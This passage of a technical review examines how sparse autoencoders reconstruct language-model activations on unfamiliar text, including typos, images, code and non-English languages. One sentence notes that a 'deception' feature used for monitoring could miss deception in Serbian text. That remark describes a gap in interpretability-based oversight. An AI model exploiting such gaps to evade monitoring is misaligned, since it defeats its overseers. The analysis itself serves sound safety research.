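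An explained variance of 0.58 on an unfamiliar language would therefore be weak evidence that the dictionary has features for that language. The comparison with the random-direction SAE isn't exact, because Korznikov and colleagues trained its encoder on 500 million tokens of web text to reconstruct that kind of text from random directions. Chance matches might help less in a language the encoder wasn't trained on. A fairer baseline would be the random-direction SAE's explained variance on the same unfamiliar text.

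### "Dark matter"

Some of the error on unfamiliar text would also occur on familiar text. Engels and colleagues call this unexplained variance "dark matter", and they studied how much of it can be predicted from the activation itself. They ran text from the Pile through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected the errors of the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries on about 247,000 activations. For each dictionary, they then fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the activation:

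error = Bx + remainder

On held-out activations, Bx explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the dictionary, with about half reported as typical. The squared length of the error was even more predictable, with a linear formula explaining 70–95% of its variance.

The dictionary with two features shows why missing directions lead to predictable errors. Its error on any activation is the third coordinate, (0, 0, x₃), which is a linear function of the activation. The error's squared length is not linear in general, but if the missing concept is always either absent or present at strength 4, the formula 4x₃ gives the correct values, 0 and 16. However, no linear formula can reproduce the jump at a threshold, where a JumpReLU feature drops a strength of 1.9 entirely but passes a strength of 2.1 unchanged.

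Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources:

- features that the SAE has not learned;
- a dense part of the activation, such as noise, that no small set of features can represent;
- mistakes that the SAE introduces when it estimates the features it has learned.

They suggest that the linear part of the error comes mostly from unlearned features and the dense part of the activation, while the nonlinear part comes mostly from the SAE's own mistakes. In the middle layers they studied, larger dictionaries with the same L0 had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error, as you would expect if larger dictionaries learn more features but don't estimate them any better.

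Other evidence for this explanation is weaker. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the two parts of the error, the new SAEs left 54% of the linear part and 59% of the nonlinear part unexplained, a small difference. Their method of separating the sources worked well on artificial activations made from an SAE's own features, but not on ones made from random vectors. The nonlinear part still affects the language model's performance, since each part raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size.

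Gao and colleagues found signs of a lower limit on the error when they trained TopK dictionaries of many sizes on GPT-4. The FVU followed this curve:

FVU = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

C is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays at 0.09. Gao and colleagues did not expect this constant at first, but including it made the curve fit much better. They suggest the activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise.

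They also fitted a formula for dictionaries trained until they stopped improving, and in that formula the limit depends on the number of active features:

limit = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

This gives about 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.16 for k = 512. The two formulas give different limits, and both extrapolate beyond the dictionaries that Gao and colleagues trained, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But both suggest that a larger dictionary would not remove all of the error, even on familiar text.

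Neither study tested text chosen to be unfamiliar to the SAE. If error does come from these three sources, the first should grow most on such text, because the text contains concepts that the dictionary never learned. Badly tuned thresholds would add to the third. The dense part could change in either direction, since it depends on the language model and not on the SAE. A researcher could check this by fitting a new matrix B to the unfamiliar text and comparing the linear and nonlinear parts with those on ordinary text. The old B would not work because it was also fitted to familiar activations.

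Dictionary size is unlikely to solve the problem. Engels and colleagues found that large dictionaries mostly struggle with the same tokens as small ones.

### Outliers that ordinary autoencoders reconstruct

Autoencoders often reconstruct inputs well even when they are unlike the training data, as *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) shows. People had used autoencoders to detect anomalies long before anyone applied SAEs to language models, on the assumption that such inputs would be reconstructed badly. Yoon, Noh and Park trained an ordinary autoencoder on MNIST's handwritten digits, then used its reconstruction error to tell digits from other images. An ordinary autoencoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers, whereas an SAE produces a long list of mostly zeros.

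They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen outlier has a higher error than a randomly chosen normal input. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random pixels | 1.00 |
| Plain grey images | 0.93 |
| Characters from other alphabets | 0.89 |
| Top of one digit joined to the bottom of another | 0.76 |
| Digits with the top or bottom half erased | 0.52 |

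The autoencoder was not trained on half digits, but it reconstructed them about as well as whole digits. In another experiment, Yoon and colleagues left one digit out of the training data at a time. When they left out 1, the AUROC was 0.13, far below chance. The autoencoder reconstructed 1s better than most of the digits it had trained on, probably because a 1 is little more than one stroke.

Yoon and colleagues explain these results mainly by compositional processing. An autoencoder seems to learn how to reconstruct the parts of an image, such as lines and curves, without learning which combinations of parts make a valid digit. It can reconstruct half a 7 because the strokes are all familiar. When the digit 9 was left out, lengthening the compressed list from 8 numbers to 64 lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.51. Yoon and colleagues suspect that longer lists make it easier to represent the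 parts separately.

They also describe a simpler cause. Encoders and decoders tend to be smooth functions, so when the training data form two clusters, the autoencoder may also reconstruct points in the empty space between them.

The compositional explanation should apply to SAEs at least as well, because an SAE's reconstruction is by design a sum of parts. The training loss doesn't penalize an SAE for being able to reconstruct activations that the training text would never produce. Text that combines familiar concepts in a new way may therefore have normal reconstruction error, as long as it doesn't need more features than the SAE can activate.

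The finding about list length is harder to apply to SAEs. An SAE's list is far longer than 64 numbers, but almost all of them are zero for any one token. The closest equivalent to list length is probably L0, the number of nonzero entries. If so, reconstruction error would be worse at revealing unfamiliar inputs in SAEs with more active features. Another difference is that Yoon and colleagues' autoencoder received the images directly, whereas an SAE receives the language model's activations rather than the text itself.

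Compositional processing also can't explain what happens to inputs that have no familiar parts. Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022), in *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, gave random pixels to 19 autoencoders trained on MNIST. The outputs often looked like digits or other written characters, and which character appeared depended on the random seed and the length of the compressed list. An SAE's reconstruction of a very strange activation might similarly depend on chance details of its training. Comparing several dictionaries trained with different seeds would help detect this, since a low error in only one of them is probably a chance match. Suresh and colleagues found that their measures of error and feature use were stable across seeds for typos, which are a much milder change than random pixels.

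## Which domains and formats are reconstructed badly?

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct English prose from a new source about as well as prose from their training source. The clearest failures so far are on multilingual text, on images in a model's early layers and, in one experiment, on multiple-choice questions. There seem to be no published measurements for several common formats, including tables and encoded text.

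### Subsets of the Pile

Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues) provides the broadest comparison. It reports delta loss separately for several subsets of the Pile, using dictionaries with about 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B and 131,000 for Gemma 2 9B. The standard evaluation uses 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and excludes special tokens, so sequence length should not affect how the subsets rank.

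Delta loss was lowest on DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of computer-generated school exercises, and highest on Europarl. Lieberum and colleagues suggest, without testing either explanation, that the exercises are easy to reconstruct because they are formulaic, and that Europarl is hard because the dictionaries were trained on mostly English text.

Formulaic text could lower delta loss in two ways. A few templates produce most of the activations, so the dictionary may have good features for them. Or the SAE may reconstruct the activations no better than usual, but its errors may fall where they add little loss, such as on the digits of an answer that the model can't work out anyway. Squared error would be low only in the first case, but the comparison by subset used only delta loss.

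A simpler possible explanation is that the exercises are familiar, since the text used to train Gemma Scope included mathematics. A researcher could separate the effects of familiarity and repetitiveness by testing a kind of formulaic text that the training data lacked.

The explanation for Europarl is easier to check because the collection includes English speeches. If the dictionaries reconstruct those well but the same speeches in Finnish badly, the problem is language; if they reconstruct both badly, the problem is something about parliamentary proceedings.

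### Wikipedia articles

*When Safety Speaks a Language* compares dictionaries on their own training mixture and on text from elsewhere. Its authors trained one dictionary for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each on 500 million tokens. The mixture was 64% text from the Pile, 35% conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1% data from research on misaligned models. They then scored the dictionaries on 200 held-out samples of this mixture and on 500 documents from WikiText-103, a collection of English Wikipedia articles. The scores are averages over all layers:

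| Model | Text | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Training mixture | 68.9 | 77.6% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WikiText-103 | 70.5 | 75.9% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Training mixture | 64.6 | 86.8% | 99.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | WikiText-103 | 69.4 | 87.4% | 98.2% |

The small differences in the last column are large relative to the loss that the SAE failed to recover. The unrecovered share doubled in Qwen, from 0.9% to 1.8%, and rose by about half in Llama. If deleting the activation raised Qwen's loss by 10 on both texts, delta loss would have doubled from 0.09 to 0.18.

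By contrast, explained variance fell slightly in Llama and rose slightly in Qwen. Delisle and Tan found that massive activations dominate the variance of Qwen 2.5 7B, so small changes in its explained variance are especially hard to interpret. The number of active features rose in both models. This was possible because these dictionaries use BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features across a batch of tokens only during training and applies a threshold afterwards.

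The paper also gives each score's spread across layers, such as ±5.4 percentage points for Llama's explained variance on the training mixture. This spread is little help in judging whether the gap between the two texts is real. That would require knowing the gap at each layer and how much it varies between documents.

WikiText-103, which the paper calls out of distribution, is a very mild shift from the Pile. The Pile contains English Wikipedia, so the dictionaries had probably learned from many similar articles, and perhaps from some of the same ones. The result is a useful lower bound on the effect of changing corpora, but very weak evidence about text that differs more from the training data.

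Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, found even less difference. They ran 300 samples each from the Pile and WikiText through five models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Pythia-160M. Explained variance was nearly the same on the two corpora, above 0.7 at every layer and above 0.8 at most. The formula inflates these scores somewhat because it divides the error by the activations' squared length instead of their variance.

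The scores also leave out a few tokens that the dictionaries reconstructed very badly. Cagnetta and Acevedo excluded every token whose squared length was more than 20 times the median for its layer, which removed less than 1% of tokens in every model. In layers 6–15 of Qwen3 8B, those tokens accounted for almost all of the reconstruction error. They were the first token of each sample and, in some samples, one other token, usually a digit in text from the Pile and the first content word after a short opening token in WikiText.

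This seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan, whose dictionaries reconstructed the dominant direction of massive activations almost perfectly. The difference may come from the training data, since some teams remove extreme activations before training. Either way, a document's average score can depend almost entirely on one or two tokens. A table of digits might score terribly because of a single number, even if the SAE reconstructs the rest well.

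Specialist text is a larger distribution shift than Wikipedia, but the evidence on how well it is reconstructed is indirect. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that dictionaries trained on a single domain explain about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's at the same L0. This suggests that a general dictionary misses much of the specialist material. It doesn't show that Gemma Scope reconstructs specialist text worse than ordinary web pages, because a single-domain dictionary also has less to learn.

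### Misspelled text

Typos are the most closely studied change of format. Suresh and colleagues began with their small TinyStories model. Both the model and its dictionaries were trained only on clean text. They added typos to an increasing share of the words in 50 validation stories. They changed each chosen word once, by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key, or flipping the case of some or all of its letters. For each share, they repeated the test with 50 random choices of typos.

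The number of distinct features from the layer 6 dictionary that became active anywhere in a story rose almost linearly with the share of corrupted words. With a typo in every word, it was nearly 30% higher than on clean text. The number of tokens can't explain the rise, because the model reads one character at a time and none of the typos change a word's length.

But the number of distinct features a text activates can rise without any change in L0, the average number active per token. Suppose a text has ten tokens, each with 20 active features. If all the tokens share 15 of their features and each has five of its own, the text activates 15 + 50 = 65 distinct features. If they share only 13 and each has seven of its own, the total is 13 + 70 = 83, or 28% more, although L0 is still 20. The rise could therefore mean that each misspelled token needs more features, or only that misspelled tokens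 share fewer features.

Suresh and colleagues say that reconstruction error rises with typos and is higher on Shakespeare and modern poetry than on TinyStories. But the figures they give are for an energy score that combines the error with the active features, so a reader can't tell from those figures alone how much worse the reconstructions became.

They then tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of academic subjects. They added typos only to the questions, not to the instructions or worked examples, and left all numbers unchanged. With typos in 5% of words, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9% at the same rate, and to 68.8% with typos in 75% of words. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from 2025, fell from 91.3% to 86.5% at 5%, even though most of its reasoning traces suggest that it detected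 the typos.

To check whether the models had memorised the original questions, Suresh and colleagues repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU designed to avoid questions that models have seen in training. With typos in 75% of words, Llama's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3% and GPT-4o mini's from 65.3% to 59.5%. The number of active features in Goodfire's layer 19 dictionary for Llama rose by up to 10.2%. They describe the trends on MMLU-CF as somewhat weaker than those on MMLU, where the number of active features also rose.

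Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, but it may be part of it. Llama lost 15.7 points on MMLU when 5% of words had typos, but only 7.4 points on MMLU-CF when 75% did. Disturbing memorised questions could plausibly explain the larger drop on MMLU, although the tests also differ in other ways.

The Llama feature counts are harder to interpret than those from TinyStories. Llama processes text as tokens, which can be pieces of words, and a misspelled word often splits into more tokens than the correct one. A misspelled question therefore tends to have more chances to activate new features. Suresh and colleagues used single characters in the toy experiment to avoid this problem.

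Typos are also much more familiar to Llama. Its pretraining text must have included many of them, as Suresh and colleagues acknowledge, and so must the million user conversations on which Goodfire trained the dictionary. Some of the extra features that Suresh and colleagues call "spurious" could be accurate. A model that recognises a typo might represent both the misspelling and several words the writer could have meant, and a good dictionary should then activate more features.

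### Whose failure is it?

The drop in MMLU accuracy comes from the language models alone. No SAE was used to answer the questions, and accuracy also fell for the two OpenAI models, whose activations were unavailable. If typos cause a model to answer a question incorrectly, a perfect SAE would exactly reproduce the activations that led to that answer, so the model would still get the question wrong.

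To measure how much the SAE adds to the errors on misspelled questions, researchers would have to run Llama with and without it on both clean and misspelled questions. If replacing Llama's activations with their reconstructions lowered accuracy by three points on clean questions and by the same amount on misspelled ones, from 51 to 48, the SAE would be handling typos about as well as clean text. If accuracy on misspelled questions fell from 51 to 38 instead, the SAE would be losing more on those questions than on clean ones. Suresh and colleagues did not run this comparison. Their results show that typos lower Llama's accuracy and activate more of the SAE's features, but not that the SAE reconstructs the activations less faithfully.

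Their speech recognition experiment has the same gap. They asked Llama questions about passages that software had transcribed from speech, with misheard and split words. Llama gave exactly the right answer 49.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the original written passages. They don't report reconstruction error or feature counts for either version, so this comparison also provides evidence only about the model, not the dictionary.

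### Chats and multiple-choice questions

Chat formatting seems to be a fairly mild change, since dictionaries trained on a base model mostly work on its chat version too. Lieberum and colleagues found that inserting the base model's dictionaries sometimes lowered the chat model's loss on users' prompts. They explain that chat training does not teach a model to predict what users will write, so a lower loss there is not evidence of a faithful reconstruction. The tokens that mark the start of a user's turn have much longer activation vectors than other tokens, and Lieberum and colleagues left them out when training dictionaries on the chat model.

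A change in the task can apparently worsen reconstruction much more. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries at five layers of LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a model that converts an image into tokens and processes them together with text. The training activations came from 1.2 million captioned images. On held-out captions, the loss recovered was fairly competitive with that of dictionaries for text-only models.

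Rajaram and colleagues then tested the dictionaries on three sets of questions about images. When they replaced the activations of only the image tokens, the model's accuracy fell slightly. When they replaced the activations of all tokens, including text, accuracy fell almost to chance and the model stopped giving coherent answers. They think the likely cause is a shift in distribution, because the dictionaries were trained mainly on captions with simple instructions, while the test used more complex multiple-choice questions.

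That is plausible, but they did not test it, and they scored the two formats differently. They used loss recovered, a forgiving measure, for captions and accuracy for questions. The dictionaries were also extremely sparse, with about five active features per token. That might be enough for a simple caption but not for a question with several possible answers, even if the dictionary has all the directions it needs. Measuring squared error on the text of both captions and questions would show whether the reconstructions were worse on the questions.

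The good result on image tokens may also partly reflect how little the model uses them in later layers. In another experiment, Rajaram and colleagues set all the image tokens' activations to zero and found that doing so after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the model's descriptions. By then, the model seems to have copied what it needs from the image into the text tokens. Three of the five dictionaries are at layers 16, 20 and 24, where even a very poor reconstruction of the image tokens might do little harm.

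### Images and text-trained dictionaries

Images are a much more extreme test for a dictionary trained only on text. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected an image encoder to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B through a single linear layer. They trained only that layer and left the language model unchanged, so the existing Gemma Scope dictionaries still worked with it. Each image became 256 vectors that entered the model in place of word tokens.

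The experiment used 5,000 examples, each with an image, a question and an answer. Each example also had a text-only version for comparison, which gave the model the relevant information in words. The experiment measured the squared reconstruction error and the fraction of active features at every layer, for both the image tokens and the text.

In the early layers, reconstruction error and feature counts for the image tokens did not match those for text. They fell in the middle-to-late layers and converged with the text values only around layer 18 of 26. The same dictionary suite can therefore reconstruct an input poorly at one depth and well at another.

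Unrelated features might have added up to the right activation by chance, which would also give a low error. To check for this, Venhoff and colleagues removed features that were active on too many inputs, took the three most active remaining features for each of 1,000 images, and asked GPT-4o whether the description of any of the three matched something in the picture. Matches became much more common at about the depth where the error fell. This makes chance a less likely explanation and suggests that the later layers represent the images with features that the model also uses for text.

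Rajaram and colleagues found something similar in LLaVA-NeXT, where image and text representations were largely separate but became more shared in deeper layers. That model was trained on images, so the pattern does not seem to depend on leaving the language model unchanged.

The size of the early failure is less certain than its existence, since Venhoff and colleagues measured it with raw squared error. Image tokens could have high error just because the linear layer produced unusually long vectors.

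These images were also unfamiliar to the language model, since Gemma 2 was trained only on text. Testing Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries on a Gemma 3 model that accepts images would be a better test of the dictionary alone, but there seems to be no published measurement of this.

### Code, markup, tables and encoded text

The Pile includes a lot of source code from GitHub, but Lieberum and colleagues discuss only the best and worst of the subsets they tested, DeepMind Mathematics and Europarl. There seem to be no published measurements that isolate reconstruction error on code, markup such as HTML, tables or encoded text such as Base64.

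We can guess from the training data that code is reasonably in-distribution for Gemma Scope, whose training text included it, and probably less so for the Qwen3 dictionaries, which were trained only on educational web pages. Base64 is likely to be rare in both training sets, and delta loss would be a poor measure of how well it is reconstructed because encoded text is so hard to predict.

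## How well do dictionaries trained mostly on English cover other languages?

Dictionaries trained mostly on English probably reconstruct other languages less well, but few researchers have measured this for individual languages. Gemma Scope's poor result on Europarl is the clearest sign of a gap, but it pools many languages into one number. Most of the other evidence is about which features activate in each language. This is weak evidence about reconstruction, because a dictionary can activate unexpected features and still reconstruct an activation well.

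### Fidelity on translation prompts

*Language Defaults Before Content* gives fidelity figures for three dictionary suites on translation prompts. The base models were prompted to translate between pairs of ten languages: English, German, Swedish, Norwegian Nynorsk, Russian, Ukrainian, Hindi, Kashmiri, Chinese and Khmer. The fidelity score is 1 − ‖x̂ − x‖/‖x‖. At 0.90, the error is 10% as long as the activation, so its squared length is about 1% of the activation's. The last column below gives this ratio of squared lengths.

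| Model | Dictionary | Active features | Fidelity | Error's share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma Scope 2, 262,000 features | 100–150 | 0.90–0.96 | 0.2–1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen-Scope, 65,536 features | 50 | 0.45–0.73 | 7–30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope, 131,072 features | 50 | 0.26–0.55 | 20–55% |

The ranges cover different layers. Training text could explain the ranking, but so could differences in model, size and sparsity. Gemma Scope 2 was trained on a multilingual mixture and Llama Scope on a mostly English one, but Gemma Scope 2 also used two to three times as many active features as the other suites.

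The scores also combine all the language pairs and come from a single position in each prompt, the colon after the target language's name. So they measure how well a dictionary reconstructs the model's state just before it writes its first Khmer word, for example, but not how well it reconstructs Khmer text. English has no separate score at that position either. The Gemma Scope dictionary used as an example earlier scored about 0.60 by the same formula on mostly English text, so Llama Scope's 0.55 may be unrelated to language.

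The figures are more useful as a limit on what features can explain, since no feature represents the reconstruction error. One experiment took activations from prompts that the models translated well and copied them into prompts that they translated badly. With the copied activation at layer 18 of Qwen, 63% of outputs were in the intended language. Subtracting sentence-specific features reduced this to 29%, but subtracting random features did the same, so the comparison could not show which features mattered. Reconstruction fidelity for Llama was too low to run the test.

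A dictionary can have a reconstruction error of only 1% and still have no small set of features for something as basic as "answer in English". In layers 15 and 16 of Gemma 3 4B, adding one direction to the activation at the colon switched most outputs into English, but the 50 most relevant features in the Gemma Scope 2 dictionary could reproduce only about half of that direction's squared length. Switching hand-checked language features on or off left the share of English outputs at 0–5%, the same as with no intervention. By contrast, 50 features reproduced 91–95% of the directions that separate Ukrainian from Russian and Nynorsk from Swedish in layers 24 and 25.

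### English and Chinese scored separately

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, reports reconstruction scores for each language. On one of its tasks, with the chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B, the mean squared error was 0.136 for English and 0.798 for Chinese. Explained variance was 99.96% for English and 99.65% for Chinese, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was almost nine times higher in Chinese. The average number of active features was similar, at 288 for English and 268 for Chinese.

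These dictionaries were trained on the task's text in both languages, so a lack of Chinese training text can't explain the gap. Qwen models aren't weak in Chinese, either. But the study is weak evidence about languages in general, because each training run used at most 420,000 tokens to fit 114,688 features, or fewer than four tokens per feature. Dictionaries with so little training could differ a lot by chance.

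The massive activations that Delisle and Tan found in Qwen 2.5 7B are another problem. Suppose a dictionary leaves 40% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained in both languages, and this direction holds 99.9% of the variance in English but 99.1% in Chinese. Explained variance would then be 99.96% in English and 99.64% in Chinese, almost exactly the reported gap, even though the dictionary handles both languages equally well. The difference in mean squared error would need another explanation, such as activations with larger norms in Chinese.

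### A dictionary trained on 61 languages

Tiny Aya is a 3.35-billion-parameter model that Cohere Labs built for more than 70 languages. It comes in a balanced version called Global and three regional ones: Fire for South Asia, Earth for Africa and West Asia, and Water for the rest of Asia. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on layer 28 of each version, using equal amounts of web text in 61 languages. These dictionaries are a useful contrast to those trained mostly on English.

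Explained variance was 94–95% for all four versions. The researchers then counted active features on FLORES, a collection of the same sentences translated into about 200 languages. The averages per token for the Global version varied widely:

| Language | Active features per token |
|---|---|
| Irish | 645 |
| Welsh | 398 |
| Yoruba, Malagasy | 218 |
| English | 143 |
| Hindi | 103 |
| Gujarati | 90 |

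The counts can differ between languages because the dictionary uses BatchTopK, with an average of 64 active features per token during training and about 140 afterwards.

Cohere Labs found that languages the tokenizer cuts into more pieces tend slightly to have fewer active features. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.16. Indic scripts are among the most finely split and have some of the lowest feature counts.

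Counting features per character instead of per token changes the order. Gujarati rises from last place to the middle, with about 74 features per character, compared with about 30 for European languages generally and 223 for Irish. The tokenizer also splits Irish slightly more finely than English, which could explain part of Irish's lead. The researchers put more trust in the range across the 59 languages other than Irish and Welsh, which is still about 2.4 to 1.

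It is unclear what the counts mean because the post gives explained variance for each version of the model but not for each language. Irish might have an unusually low error because of its 645 features, or a high error despite them. Irish activation vectors might also be longer than those of other languages, which would push more scores over the fixed thresholds. The researchers say the dictionary may represent some languages with more, weaker features, and they decline to conclude that languages with low counts are served worse.

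The Irish result also distorted the count of language-specific features. The researchers first called a feature language-specific if at least 60% of its activity came from one language. By this rule, Irish had 752 of the 941 language-specific features, mainly because so many features are active on each Irish token. After they weighted the languages equally, 226 features qualified, 93 of them Irish, and 40 of the 61 languages had one or none. About 76% of all features were active across many languages and scripts.

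In 30 Thai answers from Tiny Aya, the activity of the Thai features also had almost no correlation with answer quality (0.05). The features were as active on invented facts as on correct ones. The sample was too small to rule out a weak relationship.

The dictionaries' training text did not include six African languages (Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa and Zulu). The post concludes that the dictionaries can't represent them, but it reports no reconstruction error for them, and the many features shared across languages might capture part of the meaning. These languages would be a good test of out-of-distribution reconstruction because the Earth version of the model was built to serve them, so they are new only to the dictionary. The same dictionary's error on Yoruba, an African language that was in its training text, could serve as a comparison.

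### Features for one language and features for many

A dictionary can have features for individual languages without being trained on a balanced mix of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched for features that are active in at least 98% of the texts in one of 15 languages and less than half as often in any other. They found 540 among roughly two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, mostly in the middle and late layers. The Llama dictionaries were trained on a multilingual corpus, but the pattern was similar in Gemma Scope, whose dictionaries were not. Both sets of dictionaries take the output of each layer's MLP as input.

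*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports language-specific features in Gemma 2 2B, using parallel sentences in ten languages. One feature in layer 10 is far more active on Chinese than on the other nine languages. In layer 20, most of the languages have one feature that is much more specific to them than any other feature is.

Features that identify a language can reconstruct only what tokens in that language have in common. If every Korean token shares a component that means "this is Korean", a single feature can reproduce it, which removes a large error from every token. But that feature doesn't distinguish the Korean word for "river" from the word for "tax". For that, the dictionary needs features for the words' meanings, either specific to Korean or shared with English.

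An English dictionary can therefore cover another language only to the extent that the two languages share features. Andrylie and colleagues found that features common to at least nine of their 15 languages are mostly in the early and middle layers. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) found the most sharing in the middle layers and less toward the first and last layers. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and studied them with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the outputs of MLPs from their inputs. The pattern held whether English made up 90%, 20% or none of the model's training text.

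If this holds for larger models, a dictionary trained on English should reconstruct other languages best around the middle of the model and worse near the output, where the model prepares text in a particular language. An English dictionary could then look adequate or poor depending on which layer is tested.

### The same sentences in Serbian

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested how reliably features respond to the same meaning in different languages. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a simple rule converts one into the other, so a researcher can change the script without changing the language, wording or meaning.

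The study used 300 FLORES sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with reworded versions that native speakers checked. The model was Gemma 3 27B, and the dictionaries were from Gemma Scope 2, with 16,384 features and a target of 10–20 active features per token. Karne recorded which features were active on the last token of each text and calculated the overlap between pairs of texts:

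overlap = features active on both / features active on either

If two texts activate 15 features each and have eight in common, the overlap is 8/22, or 0.36. On average over all layers, the results were:

| What differs between the two texts | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English) | 0.63 |
| Language only (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language (English and Russian) | 0.39 |
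| The same, with unrelated meanings | 0.13 |

An English sentence and a reworded Russian translation have about three times the overlap of an unrelated pair. The overlap peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, which fits the pattern of sharing in the other studies. Llama Scope on Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, so the overlap isn't limited to dictionaries trained on multilingual text.

For the second part of the study, Karne picked out individual features that seemed to stand for a meaning. Each had to be active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, and its label on Neuronpedia had to describe content instead of a language or script. A language model writes these labels after reading the texts on which a feature is most active. The study then counted how often such a feature was inactive on other versions of the same sentence:

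| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features failed to activate on the same meaning about four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English, and a third more often when the Serbian was written in Cyrillic rather than Latin letters. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in three of the versions but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Someone monitoring a model with a feature labelled "deception" could miss deception in Serbian text in the same way, and couldn't tell from the label that this might happen.

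The fourfold figure probably overstates the problem. The features had to be active on English and Russian to enter the test, which gave both languages an advantage, so Karne treats the gaps between languages as upper bounds. Serbian had only about twice as many misses as Russian at layer 53. Running the same test on German would help, because German is common in web text but wasn't used to select the features. If German also had many more misses than English, the selection would explain much of the Serbian result. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts avoids this problem, because neither was used to select the features.

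The dictionary may also reconstruct an input well when a feature misses it. A feature can fall just below its threshold on Cyrillic text even though the activation has barely changed. A more general feature, such as one for sport, might become active instead and keep the error low, but Karne didn't examine which features became active. The results are strong evidence that a feature's label can fail in another language, but weaker evidence that the dictionary loses the meaning.

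### Four possible causes

If a dictionary reconstructs Serbian worse than English, the cause could be the dictionary's training text, the language model's weaker performance in Serbian, the way the tokenizer splits Serbian words, or the topic of the test sentences.

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that missing training text explains the Europarl results, which is plausible for any language that was rare in a dictionary's training data. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) isolates this cause by comparing English-only dictionaries with otherwise identical ones for 21 languages, but it measures control over the output language, not reconstruction. The results for Tiny Aya and for Chinese show that languages can differ in active features or error even when a dictionary was trained on all of them, so a gap between English and another language doesn't by itself show that the dictionary lacked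 data.

Models handle some languages better than others. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) tested how well activations in a Qwen model and an Aya model separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, without using an SAE. When the harmless prompts were easy to mistake for harmful ones, the AUROC dropped by 0.208 in Telugu but only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. The machine-translated prompts had almost the same measured quality in all three languages, so bad translation can't explain the difference. Across nine languages, the amount of text available in a language predicted the drop even after a correction for translation quality.

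If a model represents harmfulness less distinctly in Telugu, even a perfect dictionary would reproduce that weakness. The effect on reconstruction error is less clear, since the activations could be harder to reconstruct from a few features, or easier because they contain less detail.

The model's weakness in these languages may not be the main cause of Europarl's high delta loss. A bad reconstruction adds little loss on text that the model can't predict anyway, so the high delta loss suggests that Gemma 2 predicts text in these languages reasonably well and that the dictionaries make those predictions worse. This is only an inference, since there are no separate scores for each language.

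The Karne study can't show whether the misses come from the model or the dictionary. English is the main language of 40–45% of web pages in recent crawls, compared with 6–7% for Russian and less than 0.3% for Serbian, and about 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin letters. Misses are more common in the rarer forms of writing, but Gemma Scope 2 was trained on the same kind of text as Gemma 3, so writing that was rare for one was rare for the other.

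One problem with tokenizers is that they change what a per-token score means from one language to another. In an invented example, an English sentence has 20 tokens with a squared error of 25 each, and its Gujarati translation has 80 tokens with an error of 15 each. The Gujarati error is lower per token but more than twice as high for the whole sentence, at 1,200 against 500. A comparison between languages should report both the per-token error and the sentence total.

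The other problem is that splitting words finely changes what the model does. Harrasse and colleagues used a tokenizer trained equally on all five of their models' languages, but it still cut many Arabic words into small fragments. The models' first layers, up to layer 3, put these words back together. A dictionary trained on English for those layers would probably have learned few features for reassembling words.

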